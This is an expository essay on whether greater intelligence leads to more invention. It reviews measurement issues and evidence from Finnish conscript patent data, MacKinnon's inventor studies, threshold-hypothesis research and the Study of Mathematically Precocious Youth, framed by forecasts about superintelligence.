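# Does greater intelligence produce greater inventiveness? Intelligence, imagination, perseverance and motivation in invention

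## The question, and how intelligence and invention are measured

An invention is a new device, material, process or method that works. Most people suppose that making one takes intelligence, and forecasts about artificial intelligence often extend this assumption. If a clever person invents a few things, a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person) should invent almost everything worth inventing. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this view in 1965, in a passage now on the History of Information website under *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the first machine to beat people at every such activity would design still better ones and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The technology writer Kevin Kelly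 replies in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, on his blog The Technium, that intelligence solves little without imagination, perseverance, data and experience. In *Beyond Smart*, the essayist Paul Graham (2021) adds a motive, an obsessive interest in one particular topic.

Both sides need to measure intelligence and count inventions, but the usual ways of doing each have faults that affect the argument.

### Discovery, creativity, invention, innovation

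Writers on the subject often use these four words interchangeably. The history of the photocopier keeps them apart fairly well.

A discovery is a finding about what already exists. The European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* use the example of a railway sleeper to distinguish discovery from invention. Someone who finds that a known material withstands mechanical shock has made a discovery and cannot patent it, but someone who makes a sleeper out of the material may have an invention. The discovery behind the photocopier was photoconductivity, which means that some materials conduct electricity better when light falls on them. Physicists already knew of it when Chester Carlson, a patent attorney with a physics degree, came across it at the New York Public Library in research by the Hungarian physicist Paul Selenyi, according to the American Physical Society.

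Creativity is harder to define. In *Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton adapts the US Patent Office's tests for inventions and defines a creative idea as original, useful and surprising. He treats each quality as a quantity that can be zero, and an idea that scores zero on any of them is not creative. Reinventing the wheel is useful but not original, while a parachute made of reinforced concrete is original and surprising but useless. The more common definition requires only originality and effectiveness. *Intelligence and Creativity* fairly criticises that definition for covering only the successes that some observer has recognised and leaving out the thinking that led to them.

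Carlson's creative step came from reasoning that if ordinary photography could have produced an office copier, the big photographic companies would have built one. He therefore looked for other ways in which light affects matter. Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies* describes the scheme he arrived at. A grounded metal plate is coated with a photoconductor and given a static charge in the dark, and the image of a page is projected onto it. The charge drains away where the white paper reflects light but stays where the ink is dark. Powder of the opposite charge is dusted over the plate and sticks only to the areas still charged. The powder is then pressed onto paper and melted in place. In 1937 this was only an idea, one of more than 400 that Carlson wrote down that decade, including a raincoat with gutters.

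Carlson's idea became an invention on 22 October 1938, when it first worked. He had spent most of a year setting fire to sulphur in his kitchen in Queens before hiring Otto Kornei, an out-of-work physicist. That day the two of them copied a date and a place name from a glass slide onto wax paper.

Innovation came much later. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the international guide to measuring innovation, uses the word only for ideas and inventions that somebody has put into use or made available to users. More than 20 companies turned Carlson down. Battelle, a non-profit research institute, took on the process in 1944, and a small photographic firm called Haloid, later Xerox, bought a licence in 1947. Haloid's first copier needed about four dozen manual steps per copy, and the early testers sent it back. The machine that succeeded, the 914, reached its first customer in March 1960,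 more than 21 years after Carlson's first copy. Forecasters who promise a great deal of useful technology are promising innovations, and in Carlson's case at least, having the idea and getting it to work took a small part of the time.

### What an intelligence test measures

A full IQ test typically consists of 11 to 17 smaller tests, covering memory, basic mathematics, spatial reasoning and reasoning by analogy, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, a paper on bird cognition that starts from the human case. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, even when the tasks look unrelated, and this is among the most replicated findings in psychology.

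Because the scores rise and fall together, a statistical technique called factor analysis can extract from them a single number per person that accounts for as much of the shared variation as possible. Psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's test scores. The rest reflects narrower abilities and measurement error. The general factor does not depend much on who wrote the test. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group takes two quite different sets of tests, the two general factors rank people in much the same order.

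Researchers have not settled what *g* is. Some take it for a real property of the mind, such as mental speed. Others favour the sampling model. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this model, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, so their scores correlate even if no single underlying ability exists. The dispute does not affect predictions of which people will invent, since the ranking of people holds under either account. It matters more for machines, because if the correlations arise from how human minds use shared processes across tasks, a machine built differently need not show the same pattern and could be excellent at one kind of reasoning and poor at another.

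Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. That seems too strong for comparisons among people, given how stable their ranking is. He has a point about machines, but his objection doesn't apply to Good's definition, because a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity is ahead however one weighs the activities.

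### The IQ scale and its missing unit

An intelligence test's raw score is the number of right answers. Test-makers convert it so that the comparison group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, of 15. On the usual bell curve, about two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The comparison group has to be recent because raw scores drift from one generation to the next. For this reason, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), which used the Finnish army's tests of its conscripts, rescaled the scores separately for each year of entry. An IQ of 100 therefore means an average score within the comparison group, and the level of ability it represents can differ between groups.

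IQ points have no true zero, unlike inches, litres and grams, so nobody can say what "ten times as intelligent" would mean. The psychologist Richard Haier (2014) points this out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*. Everyday temperature scales have the same problem. The number in 20°C is twice the number in 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, a person with an IQ of 120 scores 9% higher than a person with an IQ of 110. If the same two people are scored in standard deviations above the average, which is equally legitimate, they get 1.33 and 0.67, so the first person's score is twice the second's.

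According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, IQ scores are at best ordinal, which means they rank people, but equal gaps in score are not necessarily equal gaps in ability. The difference in ability between scores of 100 and 110 may be larger or smaller than the difference between 130 and 140, and we can't tell which from the test.

IQ ranks people against one another, so the scale stops working far above the human range. On a strict bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and only about eight billion people are alive. Ten times the average score would be 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above the mean, and there is no one at that level to rank a machine against. Some measures of a machine do have a true zero, such as how many problems it solves in a day, how long it takes and what it costs to run, so it makes sense to call a system ten times as fast as an engineer.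 But IQ has no true zero, so a forecast of the form "so many times the intelligence, so many times the inventions" cannot use it to put a number on the increase in intelligence.

### Counting inventions

Graham remarks that intelligence is much easier to measure than the value of new ideas. Economists mostly use patents as an imperfect substitute. A patent is public and dated, it names the inventors, and an examiner has checked that the invention is new and not obvious. Researchers can also match patents to other records. Aghion and colleagues linked European patent filings to tax data and army test scores for about 350,000 Finnish men born between 1961 and 1984.

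Patents exclude mere discoveries, however important. They also exclude inventions that a firm prefers to keep secret, and the OECD lists secrecy among the ordinary ways of protecting knowledge. Yet they include many inventions that never come to anything, because an inventor can hold a patent without selling or even building the invention. Carlson applied for his first patent a year before he had a working copy, and the idea earned him nothing until 1947. A count of patents would include it even if no company had ever taken it up. Credit is also hard to assign, because the average patent in the Finnish data has two inventors, one has 14, and the record does not show who did what.

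Patent counts also don't measure the quality of inventions. Robert Gundlach, a physicist who joined Haloid in 1952, eventually earned 155 patents related to xerography. Carlson, who thought of the process, received about three dozen for his later work as the company's consultant.

To correct for this, researchers count citations, the references that later patents make to an earlier one. Aghion and colleagues took each inventor's most cited patent and counted the citations it received in its first five years. Citations are probably the best correction available, but they favour ideas that catch on fast. For Carlson, a five-year count would have ended well before Haloid signed its licence. A few inventors also hold a great many of the patents and citations, so an average can depend on a handful of people.

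Psychologists more often use questionnaires. The Creative Achievement Questionnaire covers ten fields, including inventions and scientific discovery. For each field, respondents choose from eight statements ranging from no training or achievement to published work or awards. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) point out that most people score low, so the questionnaire distinguishes poorly between people at the bottom, and that the short scales for single fields are not very reliable. The newer Inventory of Creative Activities and Achievements spreads scores out better and measures creative activity separately from creative achievement. Neither measures invention specifically. The older questionnaire's total combines inventions with fields such as dance, cookery and architecture, so someone can score well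 without having invented anything. The people in these studies are also young, 27 on average, so many future inventors will have had little time to invent.

The remaining method is to ask experts, either by having judges rate a piece of work or by counting prizes. Judges can recognise quality that counts don't measure, but they can also miss it for decades. Simonton gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity was recognised only after his death. An example from invention is Carlson's xerography. One of the Battelle engineers recalled that at least half the people there who knew about it thought it was a stupid idea.

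### Correlation, and what a weak one can hide

Studies of intelligence and invention mostly report their results as a correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, if five engineers have IQs of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 and hold 1, 0, 2, 4 and 3 patents respectively, the averages are 110 and 2. Multiplying each engineer's difference from the average IQ by their difference from the average number of patents, then adding the five products, gives 80. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for IQ and 10 for patents. The correlation is 80 divided by the square root of 1,000 × 10, or 0.8.

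Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which here is 0.64, or 64%. With no information about the same five engineers, the best guess is 2 patents for each, and the squared errors of those guesses add up to 10. Predicting from their IQs with the best straight line, which adds 0.08 patents per IQ point, lowers that total by 64%, to 3.6.

Real correlations are far smaller. Karwowski and colleagues pooled 30 studies and found a correlation of *r* = 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, which corresponds to 2.6% of the variance. Errors in measuring either one lower the correlation. Allowing for a typical amount of error, they estimated it at about 0.21, or a little over 4% of the variance.

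Variance explained is a poor guide to how much intelligence matters when the outcome is rare, as inventing is. Of the roughly 350,000 men in the Finnish study, 4,754 were inventors, and 19% of those inventors came from the top 5% of IQ scores. About one in 20 men in the top group was an inventor, compared with about one in 87 of the rest, so the rate was about four and a half times as high in the top group. Yet the correlation between being in the top group and being an inventor is only about 0.08, which explains just over half of one per cent of the variance.

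Both figures are correct. The correlation is low because almost no one in either group is an inventor, so knowing a man's group barely helps predict whether he is one. That matters to a company choosing between two applicants, but the rates are more useful for estimating how many inventors to expect among 10,000 such men. The correlation could not have been very high. Even if all 4,754 inventors had come from the top 5%, it would have reached only about 0.5, because nearly three quarters of the men in that group would never have patented anything.

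## How well intelligence predicts who invents

The best evidence on this question comes from Aghion and colleagues, who linked Finnish men's army test scores to their patents. Studies of inventors often start from volunteers or from people who already have a patent. In the Finnish data, the test came first, and most of the country's young men took it whether or not they were interested in inventing.

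Finnish conscripts take a two-hour multiple-choice test early in their service, at about age 20. The researchers used only the visuospatial part, in which the conscript finds the piece that completes a pattern, because schooling seems to affect it less than the verbal and arithmetic parts. "IQ" in their main results therefore means skill at pattern puzzles, a reasonable but incomplete measure of general intelligence. Their patent count stops in 2012, when the youngest men were 28, so some men they class as non-inventors will have invented something since.

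### The chance of inventing at each level of IQ

The paper's summary statistics make it possible to work out how many men in each IQ group became inventors.

| IQ group | Share of all inventors | Share of the group who invented |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Second tenth | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Third tenth | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Fourth tenth | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Fifth tenth | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Sixth tenth | 8.2% | 1.0% |
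| Seventh tenth | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Eighth tenth | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| Ninth tenth | 18.4% | 2.5% |
| Next-to-top 5% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

A man in the top 5%, which on a bell curve means an IQ of about 125 or more, was roughly 25 times as likely to invent as a man in the lowest tenth. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the very highest scorers were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. The rate rises by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 at each step, so the largest absolute gains come at the top. However, the table groups together everyone above about 125, so it would not show a levelling-off further up.

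High scorers were also more likely to become "star" inventors, meaning those with at least one patent that drew five or more citations in its first five years. With family background held constant, scoring in the top 5% rather than the fifth decile raised a man's chance of becoming a star inventor by 0.42 percentage points, about three times the average man's chance. It raised his chance of inventing anything at all by 3.5 points, or 2.6 times the average.

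### The best predictor explains under 1% of the variance

To compare IQ with family background, Aghion and colleagues fitted a linear model, which starts from a baseline chance of inventing and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each of a man's characteristics: his IQ group, his parents' income, occupation and education, and controls such as age, region and language. IQ accounted for 0.8% of the variance in who invents, far more than any other factor. Parents' education accounted for 0.2% and parents' income for almost none. The whole model explained 1.7% of the variance.

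Using the rates in the table to predict which men invent, IQ group alone explains only about 1.1% of the variance. This drops to 0.8% once the model allows for family background. The figures can be this low despite the 25-fold rise in the table because inventing is so rare.

Even in the top 5%, about 95% of the men had no patent. A firm that hired 1,000 men at random from the top 5% would get about 49 inventors, compared with 13 or 14 if it hired from the whole sample. Hiring only from the top 5% would exclude 81% of the inventors in the data, about 3,900 of 4,754. Men outside the top 5% are much less likely to invent, but there are 18 times as many of them.

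Imagination, perseverance and motivation surely account for some of the unexplained 98.3%, but not all of it. Some reflects jobs and luck, and a good part would remain even if the model included every relevant trait, because a man with a 5% chance of inventing either invents or doesn't, and neither outcome matches a prediction of 5%.

### Brothers, parents and degrees

IQ could predict invention without contributing to it. Educated parents, for example, might raise sons who do well on tests and also go into engineering. Controlling for recorded family characteristics narrows the gap between the top 5% and the fifth tenth only modestly, from about 4.1 percentage points to 3.5. But parents differ in many ways that registers don't record, so Aghion and colleagues also compared brothers.

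Among 82,054 men who had a brother born within three years of them, the brother with the higher IQ score was more likely to invent. Scoring in the top 5% added 3.2 percentage points to a man's chance of inventing in comparisons within families, against 3.5 in an analysis of the same men that ignored family. For brothers born at most a year apart, the within-family figure was still about 2.7. This suggests that the advantage of a high IQ owes little to anything brothers share, such as family money or parenting style.

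The result did not hold in one version of the test, which was limited to 4,117 men with a brother born in the same year, presumably mostly twins. The estimate was −0.3 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. At the average rate, that group would contain only about 55 inventors, so this is weak evidence against the result. Still, twins grow up in more similar conditions than other brothers do, so a positive result there would have been reassuring. Comparisons of brothers also can't rule out the influence of other traits on which they differ. If the more curious brother also tends to score higher, some of the apparent effect of intelligence is due to curiosity.

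IQ is the strongest predictor only when the model leaves out the men's own education. About 48% of the inventors had a master's degree in science or engineering, compared with 5% of the other men, and another 11% had a doctorate in those fields, compared with 0.5%. When the researchers added education to the model, the advantage of the top 5% by IQ fell from 3.5 points to 1.6, while a technical master's degree added 10 points and a technical doctorate 22. In that model, education accounted for 6% of the variance and IQ for 0.13%.

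Holding education constant may hide part of the effect of intelligence, because intelligence helps people get degrees, and the degrees may help them become inventors. In the same data, being in the top 5% by IQ raised a man's chance of a master's degree by 17 percentage points. But an engineering degree also reflects an interest in engineering, and it leads to jobs in which a company pays people to invent and files the patents for them. The Finnish records can't separate these effects, but among men with the same level and type of education, those with higher scores were still more likely to invent.

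### Doctors and lawyers

To test whether high scorers are just more likely to enter any demanding profession, Aghion and colleagues ran the same model, without the man's own education, for doctors and for lawyers, each about 0.5% of the sample. Being in the top 5% by IQ raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 0.56 percentage points, slightly more than the average man's chance of becoming one. It made no detectable difference to the chance of becoming a lawyer.

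Parents' education mattered more for doctors and lawyers than for inventors, and IQ mattered less. Of the variance that the model could assign to specific characteristics, parents' education accounted for 40% among doctors, 53% among lawyers and 16% among inventors. IQ accounted for 8%, 5% and 66%, respectively.

This is good evidence that invention draws on reasoning ability more than those professions do, or at least that family background has less influence on who becomes an inventor. The choice of test may exaggerate the contrast, though, because pattern puzzles are closer to engineering than to law and the comparison used no verbal scores. When the researchers analysed all three parts of the test together for inventors, each part separately predicted invention. Being in the top 5% added 2.2 points for pattern puzzles, 1.9 for arithmetic and 1.5 for the verbal part.

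### If everyone were in the top tenth

Aghion and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every man were in the top tenth by IQ. They kept each man's family, age and region unchanged, randomly assigned everyone outside the top tenth to its upper or lower half, and averaged the model's predictions. The share of men who invent rose from 1.35% to 3.8%, which would mean about 13,500 inventors instead of 4,754, or 283 for every 100 today. Giving every man a father with a master's degree would raise the number to 216 per 100, and giving every man a father in the top tenth of incomes would raise it only to 128.

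This is a rough calculation, and they present it as one. It assumes that the higher IQ would itself cause the extra inventing, which the comparison of brothers only partly supports. It also lets education rise with IQ. Holding each man's education fixed lowers the figure from 283 to 181.

The calculation also ignores competition. By the same method, putting everyone in the top tenth would produce 86% more doctors, even though Finnish medical schools have limited places and fill them by competitive examination. Research jobs are limited too, and two people can't both patent the same device. Because IQ is a ranking, not everyone can literally be in the top tenth, but the calculation can be read as raising everyone's ability. That should produce more inventors if high scorers invent more because they reason better. It would change little if they invent more because they beat others to degree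 courses and laboratory jobs. The result depends heavily on how much each explanation contributes, which the data don't show.

Even taken at face value, the calculation estimates the number of inventors, not inventions. It also covers only raising men to a level of ability that some 37,000 others in the sample had already reached, so it gives no estimate for a level that nobody has reached.

Six years later the same team published a much-changed version, *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023). It covers 1.45 million men and women and 9,844 inventors, and its main subject is parents' education. IQ appears only in a supporting analysis of 421,729 men. The highest scorers still have a five-to-six-fold advantage, and the team adds that the rise at the top is even steeper for scores on the whole test than for scores on the pattern puzzles alone. The article's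 main text leaves out the comparison of brothers, the contrast with doctors and lawyers, the breakdown of variance by IQ and the near-tripling. Nothing in the article contradicts these results, but their source is the 2017 working paper.

The article does strengthen the case that other things matter among people with the same IQ. New universities opened in Finland while many of the parents were growing up, so whether a parent had one nearby at 19 was largely a matter of chance. Aghion and colleagues used this to estimate how a parent's degree affects a child's chance of inventing. Among the men with test scores, having a parent with a master's degree raised that chance by 4.6 percentage points, or by 2.9 with the son's own IQ held constant. That is nearly as much as the advantage of being in the top 5% by IQ. About 1.2% of the men were inventors but only 0.16% of the women, and intelligence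 can hardly explain this difference, since men and women have much the same average IQ. Childhood contact with inventors may help to explain such gaps.

### Creative achievement more broadly

Patents capture only one kind of creative work. Karwowski and colleagues covered many kinds and found an overall correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. The correlation was 0.19 for science, in which they included engineering and architecture, 0.09 for the arts, and 0.06 for everyday creativity such as cooking and humour.

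The correlation for science, 0.19, is the most relevant to invention, and it is small. If both measures followed a bell curve, it would mean that the more intelligent of two people picked at random had achieved more about 56 times in 100. The Finnish table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. The two results are fairly close, given that one team used patent records for most of a country's men and the other relied mainly on questionnaires.

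The overall correlation looks solid. It draws on 117 correlations and 21,748 people, and it stays between 0.159 and 0.173 when any one correlation is left out. Kim's 2008 meta-analysis, mostly of older studies, found a correlation of 0.17. The result for science is less secure, because Kim found a correlation of only 0.06 there.

The true link may be somewhat stronger. Applying the same correction for measurement error as for the overall figure would raise the correlation for science to about 0.25, or 6% of the variance. The correlations may also be lower because the participants were young. Karwowski and colleagues also excluded studies of gifted students, and so left out many of the people most likely to go on to major achievements, including those in the top 1%, whom a separate body of research covers.

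Youth may be less of a problem than it seems. An earlier study led by Karwowski tested children at 11 and 13 and recorded their creative achievements at 52. The correlation was 0.05 with a test of pattern puzzles and 0.09 with a broader intelligence test, both lower than the average among the younger samples. The gap of about forty years between the tests and the questionnaire may have weakened the link, but waiting until people are older evidently doesn't guarantee a higher correlation. A pooled correlation also can't show whether the link changes at some level of intelligence, because it measures only how well a straight line fits.

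### Inventors and their colleagues

Most Finnish men never had a job in which they were likely to invent anything. Among people who do have such jobs, differences in intelligence may matter much less. MacKinnon (1962), in *Intellect and Motive in Scientific Inventors*, compared 45 research scientists at three Californian firms that worked on guided missiles and electronics. He classed 27 of them as inventors because they held a patent, had applied for one or had formally disclosed an invention. All 45 took the Concept Mastery Test, a difficult test of vocabulary and verbal analogies with its own scale, on which graduate students average 119. The inventors averaged 118.9 and the 18 non-inventors 117.3.

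This result is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter. The groups were so small, and scores varied so much within each, that the real difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 17 points in the non-inventors' favour to 20 points in the inventors'. The firms had also already selected these scientists. Of the 45, 28 had doctorates, and the lowest-scoring inventor got 72, when Air Force captains averaged 60. With so few low scorers, the study can't show how a low score affects a person's chances of inventing.

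In a comment printed with the paper, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted whether the two groups really differed. Accidents help decide whose name goes on an industrial patent, and firms vary in what they patent and what they keep secret, so some of the "non-inventors" may have invented things without being named on a patent.

Kuhn did think one difference stood out, which was how the scientists described their research habits. They had sorted 56 statements by how well each described them, and the answers fell into eight types. Just over half of the inventors were either "initiators", who start generating ideas as soon as they meet a problem, or "diagnosticians", who spot faults quickly and improvise solutions. Only one of the 18 non-inventors was either type. The non-inventors were more often "methodologists", absorbed in questions of method, or "zealots", who saw themselves as tireless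 researchers with exceptional mathematical skills. The numbers are small and the scientists were describing themselves, but these types separate the two groups far better than the test did.

MacKinnon also tested 14 members of the International Inventors Association who invented in their spare time. Eleven worked in skilled trades, and only three had a bachelor's degree. They averaged 50.8 on the test, the lowest of any group he had given it to. Yet they held an average of 1.25 patents each, compared with 0.88 for the inventors in the laboratories, although the laboratory figure is probably too low because much of the work there was secret. One of the spare-time inventors held 11 patents, the most of anyone in either group, but scored 6 on the test, the second-lowest score of anyone MacKinnon's institute had tested.

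He scored 6 despite giving 87 correct answers, because the test takes off a full point for each wrong vocabulary answer and half a point for each wrong analogy. The instructions tell people not to guess, but he guessed anyway, got at least 81 answers wrong and lost nearly all the points he had gained. If only correct answers count, he was about level with the other independents, who averaged 85, and still far behind the laboratory inventors, who averaged 139. So the penalty for guessing explains his extraordinarily low score but not the gap between the groups. Schooling probably explains much of that gap, since a vocabulary test favours people who have had more of it. We don't know how he would have done on the Finnish army's pattern puzzles.

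MacKinnon thought the guessing reflected such inventors' willingness to "cut and try", which means making something, seeing whether it works and trying something else if it doesn't. Wrong answers lose marks on the test, but inventors don't penalise themselves for failed attempts, and the more they try, the better their chances of finding something that works. On this view, the test understates the ability such inventors can bring to an invention.

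To check the idea, MacKinnon gave each inventor one point for a disclosure, two for a patent application and three for a patent, and compared the totals with the share of test answers that were wrong. Among the independents, those who made more errors had invented more (r = 0.49). Among the laboratory inventors, the correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.16). The idea is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.49 could be chance. The man with 11 patents held well over half of the group's total and also made a great many errors, so he may account for most of the correlation.

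## Whether more intelligence keeps helping at the top

In the Finnish data, the chance of inventing rises at every step of the IQ scale, but the top step groups everyone above about 125. Forecasts about superintelligence depend on what happens within and beyond that range. According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity up to a certain level, usually put at IQ 120, and makes little or no difference beyond it. If so, a machine that already reasoned as well as a bright engineer would become only slightly more inventive by reasoning better.

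### Guilford's triangle

Many researchers credit the threshold hypothesis to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, but *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) points out that he made a different claim. Guilford studied divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question, such as uses for a brick. He wrote that a high IQ doesn't guarantee a high score for divergent thinking but is "almost a necessary condition" for one.

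On a scatter plot with IQ along the bottom and divergent thinking up the side, his claim predicts a triangle. People with low IQs all score low on divergent thinking, while people with high IQs range from low to high, so the top left corner is empty. A threshold predicts a bend, with the average score rising up to IQ 120 and then levelling off. A plot can be triangular without a bend, because the average can keep rising across the whole IQ range. In 1973, Guilford and a colleague, Christensen, reported that most of their plots were triangular but none had a bend, and they rejected the threshold.

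### Looking for the bend

The oldest test of the threshold hypothesis splits a sample at IQ 120 and compares the correlation between intelligence and creativity in the two groups. The correlation should be lower in the upper group if there is a threshold, but it would also be lower if the relationship were a straight line. For example, if IQ and creativity both followed a bell curve and had a straight-line correlation of 0.3 across the whole population, the correlation would be about 0.26 among people below 120 and 0.13 among people above it, because IQs in the upper group differ so little. The upper group is also small, and most intelligence tests have too few hard questions to rank its members well.

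With segmented regression, researchers don't have to choose the cut-off in advance. They try many possible breakpoints, fit one straight line to the people below each and another to the people above, and check whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues used it on data from 297 adults in 2013 and found a threshold at an IQ of about 85 when they counted ideas, and at 100 or 120 when they took originality into account. They found no threshold for creative achievement, which is closer to invention.

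Weiss and colleagues list nine earlier studies, five of which reported a threshold, at IQs ranging from 85 to 120. If there were a real limit on the usefulness of intelligence, studies should find it at roughly the same IQ. The two studies that deliberately included many gifted students, and so had the most people above the supposed limit, found no threshold.

Weiss and colleagues then ran their own tests on 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 and 438 adults. The younger group had two minutes per object to list uses for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe. The adults took six tests, such as inventing names and combining objects. Creativity scores correlated with intelligence at 0.19 in the younger group and 0.27 in the adults. Using segmented regression, the researchers found no significant breakpoint in either sample. They also found no systematic change with a third method, which re-estimated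 the structure of the creativity scores at seven points between IQs of about 78 and 122.

Weiss and colleagues also checked whether the scores spread out more at some levels of IQ than at others, and found that they did not. They treat this as evidence against a threshold, but it is better evidence against Guilford's triangle, because scores could spread just as evenly around the bent line that a threshold would produce.

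They advise abandoning the threshold altogether. The burden of proof lies with the threshold's supporters, who have never explained why it should exist, but these two samples can't settle what happens at the top. Only 47 people in one and 43 in the other scored above 120, and even 47 is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from none.

### Measuring the empty corner

Necessary condition analysis tests Guilford's original claim. The analyst plots creativity against IQ, draws a line along the upper left edge of the points, and measures the empty area above it as a share of the whole plot. Suppose IQs in a sample run from 70 to 140 and creativity scores from 0 to 20, and the best score at each IQ rises from 10 at IQ 70 to 20 at IQ 105. The empty corner is then a triangle 35 points wide and 10 high, with an area of 175 out of 1,400, or 12.5%. The line also gives the lowest IQ at which anyone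 in the sample could be expected to reach a given score, such as about 88 for a score of 15.

A single person with an IQ of 75 and a score of 19 would fill most of the empty corner. The corner may also be empty because few people in the sample have low IQs. Weiss and colleagues similarly object that the method ignores sampling error and is very sensitive to outliers. Even a real minimum level of intelligence would not show whether more intelligence helps above it.

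*Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?* (Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to 854 children, 238 of them with IQs above 130. Segmented regression found no significant breakpoint in the relationship between total IQ and any part of creative potential. Necessary condition analysis did find minimum levels. Children needed a certain total IQ, or a certain level of reasoning with new material, to do well at combining ideas into a single product, and a certain processing speed to do well at producing many ideas. These results are compatible because high creativity can require a minimum level of intelligence without there being a level above which more intelligence stops helping. With so many children above 130, this study is also a better test for such an upper limit than the one by Weiss and colleagues.

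### A test hard enough for the top 1%

Listing uses for a shoe is very different from inventing something. The best evidence on patents at the top of the intelligence range comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 people since they were about 12 or 13. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later ran it at Vanderbilt University.

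In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that earlier researchers saw a threshold because their studies could not have detected any benefit from intelligence above it. Finding differences within the top 1% requires a test with enough hard questions, a large sample, an outcome that is rare even among able people, and a follow-up long enough for them to achieve it.

Stanley solved the first problem by giving children a test meant for much older students. Usually, children who do very well on their school's ordinary tests take the SAT before they turn 13. The SAT is an American college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds, with mathematical and verbal parts each marked from 200 to 800. These children's scores spread out much as those of ordinary 17-year-olds do. If they took it at 17, nearly all would score close to the maximum, and the exam couldn't separate the able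 from the exceptionally able. In the study's early decades, a score of 500 in mathematics put a child in the top 1 in 200 for their age, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

*Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) reports on 2,409 participants from the top 1%. At least 25 years after they took the SAT, a search of patent databases found 817 patents in their names. According to *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development to the Longitudinal Study* (Benbow and Lubinski, 2009), 176 of the participants, or 7.3%, held all of these patents. The patent rate among Americans generally is about 1%.

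The rate also differed within the top 1%. Of the participants in the top quarter by total SAT score, 13.2% held a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter. *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (Kell and Lubinski, 2014) gives the average scores of the quarters and the figures for an even more select group, the top 1 in 10,000. The table adds two comparison groups, a similarly select sample from Duke University and graduate students in leading American science programmes.

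| Group | Share with at least one patent |
|---|---|
| American population | about 1% |
| Top 1%, bottom quarter (average SAT 858) | 4.8% |
| Top 1%, top quarter (average SAT 1231) | 13.2% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Stanley's study | 15% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Duke University | 9% |
| Science graduate students | 26.6% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a threshold at an IQ of 120. Everyone in the top 1% has an IQ of roughly 137 or more, but the top quarter of that group was nearly three times as likely as the bottom quarter to hold a patent. The pattern is less clear at higher levels. The two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 were about equally able, but one had a higher patent rate than the top quarter and the other had a lower one.

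### The same degree, a different score

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers patent more only because they go further in education. They grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree: bachelor's, master's or doctorate. In each group, participants who had scored higher in mathematics before age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after also accounting for the university's standing.

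This agrees with the Finnish comparison of men with the same education and extends it to differences within the top 1%. But a degree is a coarse measure, because two people with doctorates may work in different fields and may differ in whether their employers file patents.

### Selection and opportunity

Men in the sample were about eight times as likely as women to hold a patent, 10.6% against 1.3%, according to Park. Although the women were all in the top 1% by ability, their rate was barely above that of the general population. The men had scored somewhat higher on average, but far too little to explain the gap. The gap also complicates the comparison of quarters, because boys tended to score higher and the top quarter must have contained more of them. Some of that quarter's advantage in patents may therefore come from whatever else made men more likely to patent.

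Career also influences who obtains patents. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, 14.5% of the first group held patents, against 26.6% of the former graduate students. Among those in the first group who had qualified on their mathematics score, the figure was 19.0%. The researchers had chosen the graduate students because they were on a path that often leads to patents, while many in the first group had become doctors, lawyers or executives.

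The kind of ability matters too. Participants who later patented something had averaged 626 in mathematics and 471 in the verbal part, while those who later published books or other literary work had averaged 561 and 567, a slightly higher total. Future patent-holders also stood out in spatial reasoning. The Duke sample described in *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) had fewer patent-holders than Stanley's. Its mixture of verbal and mathematical talent may explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

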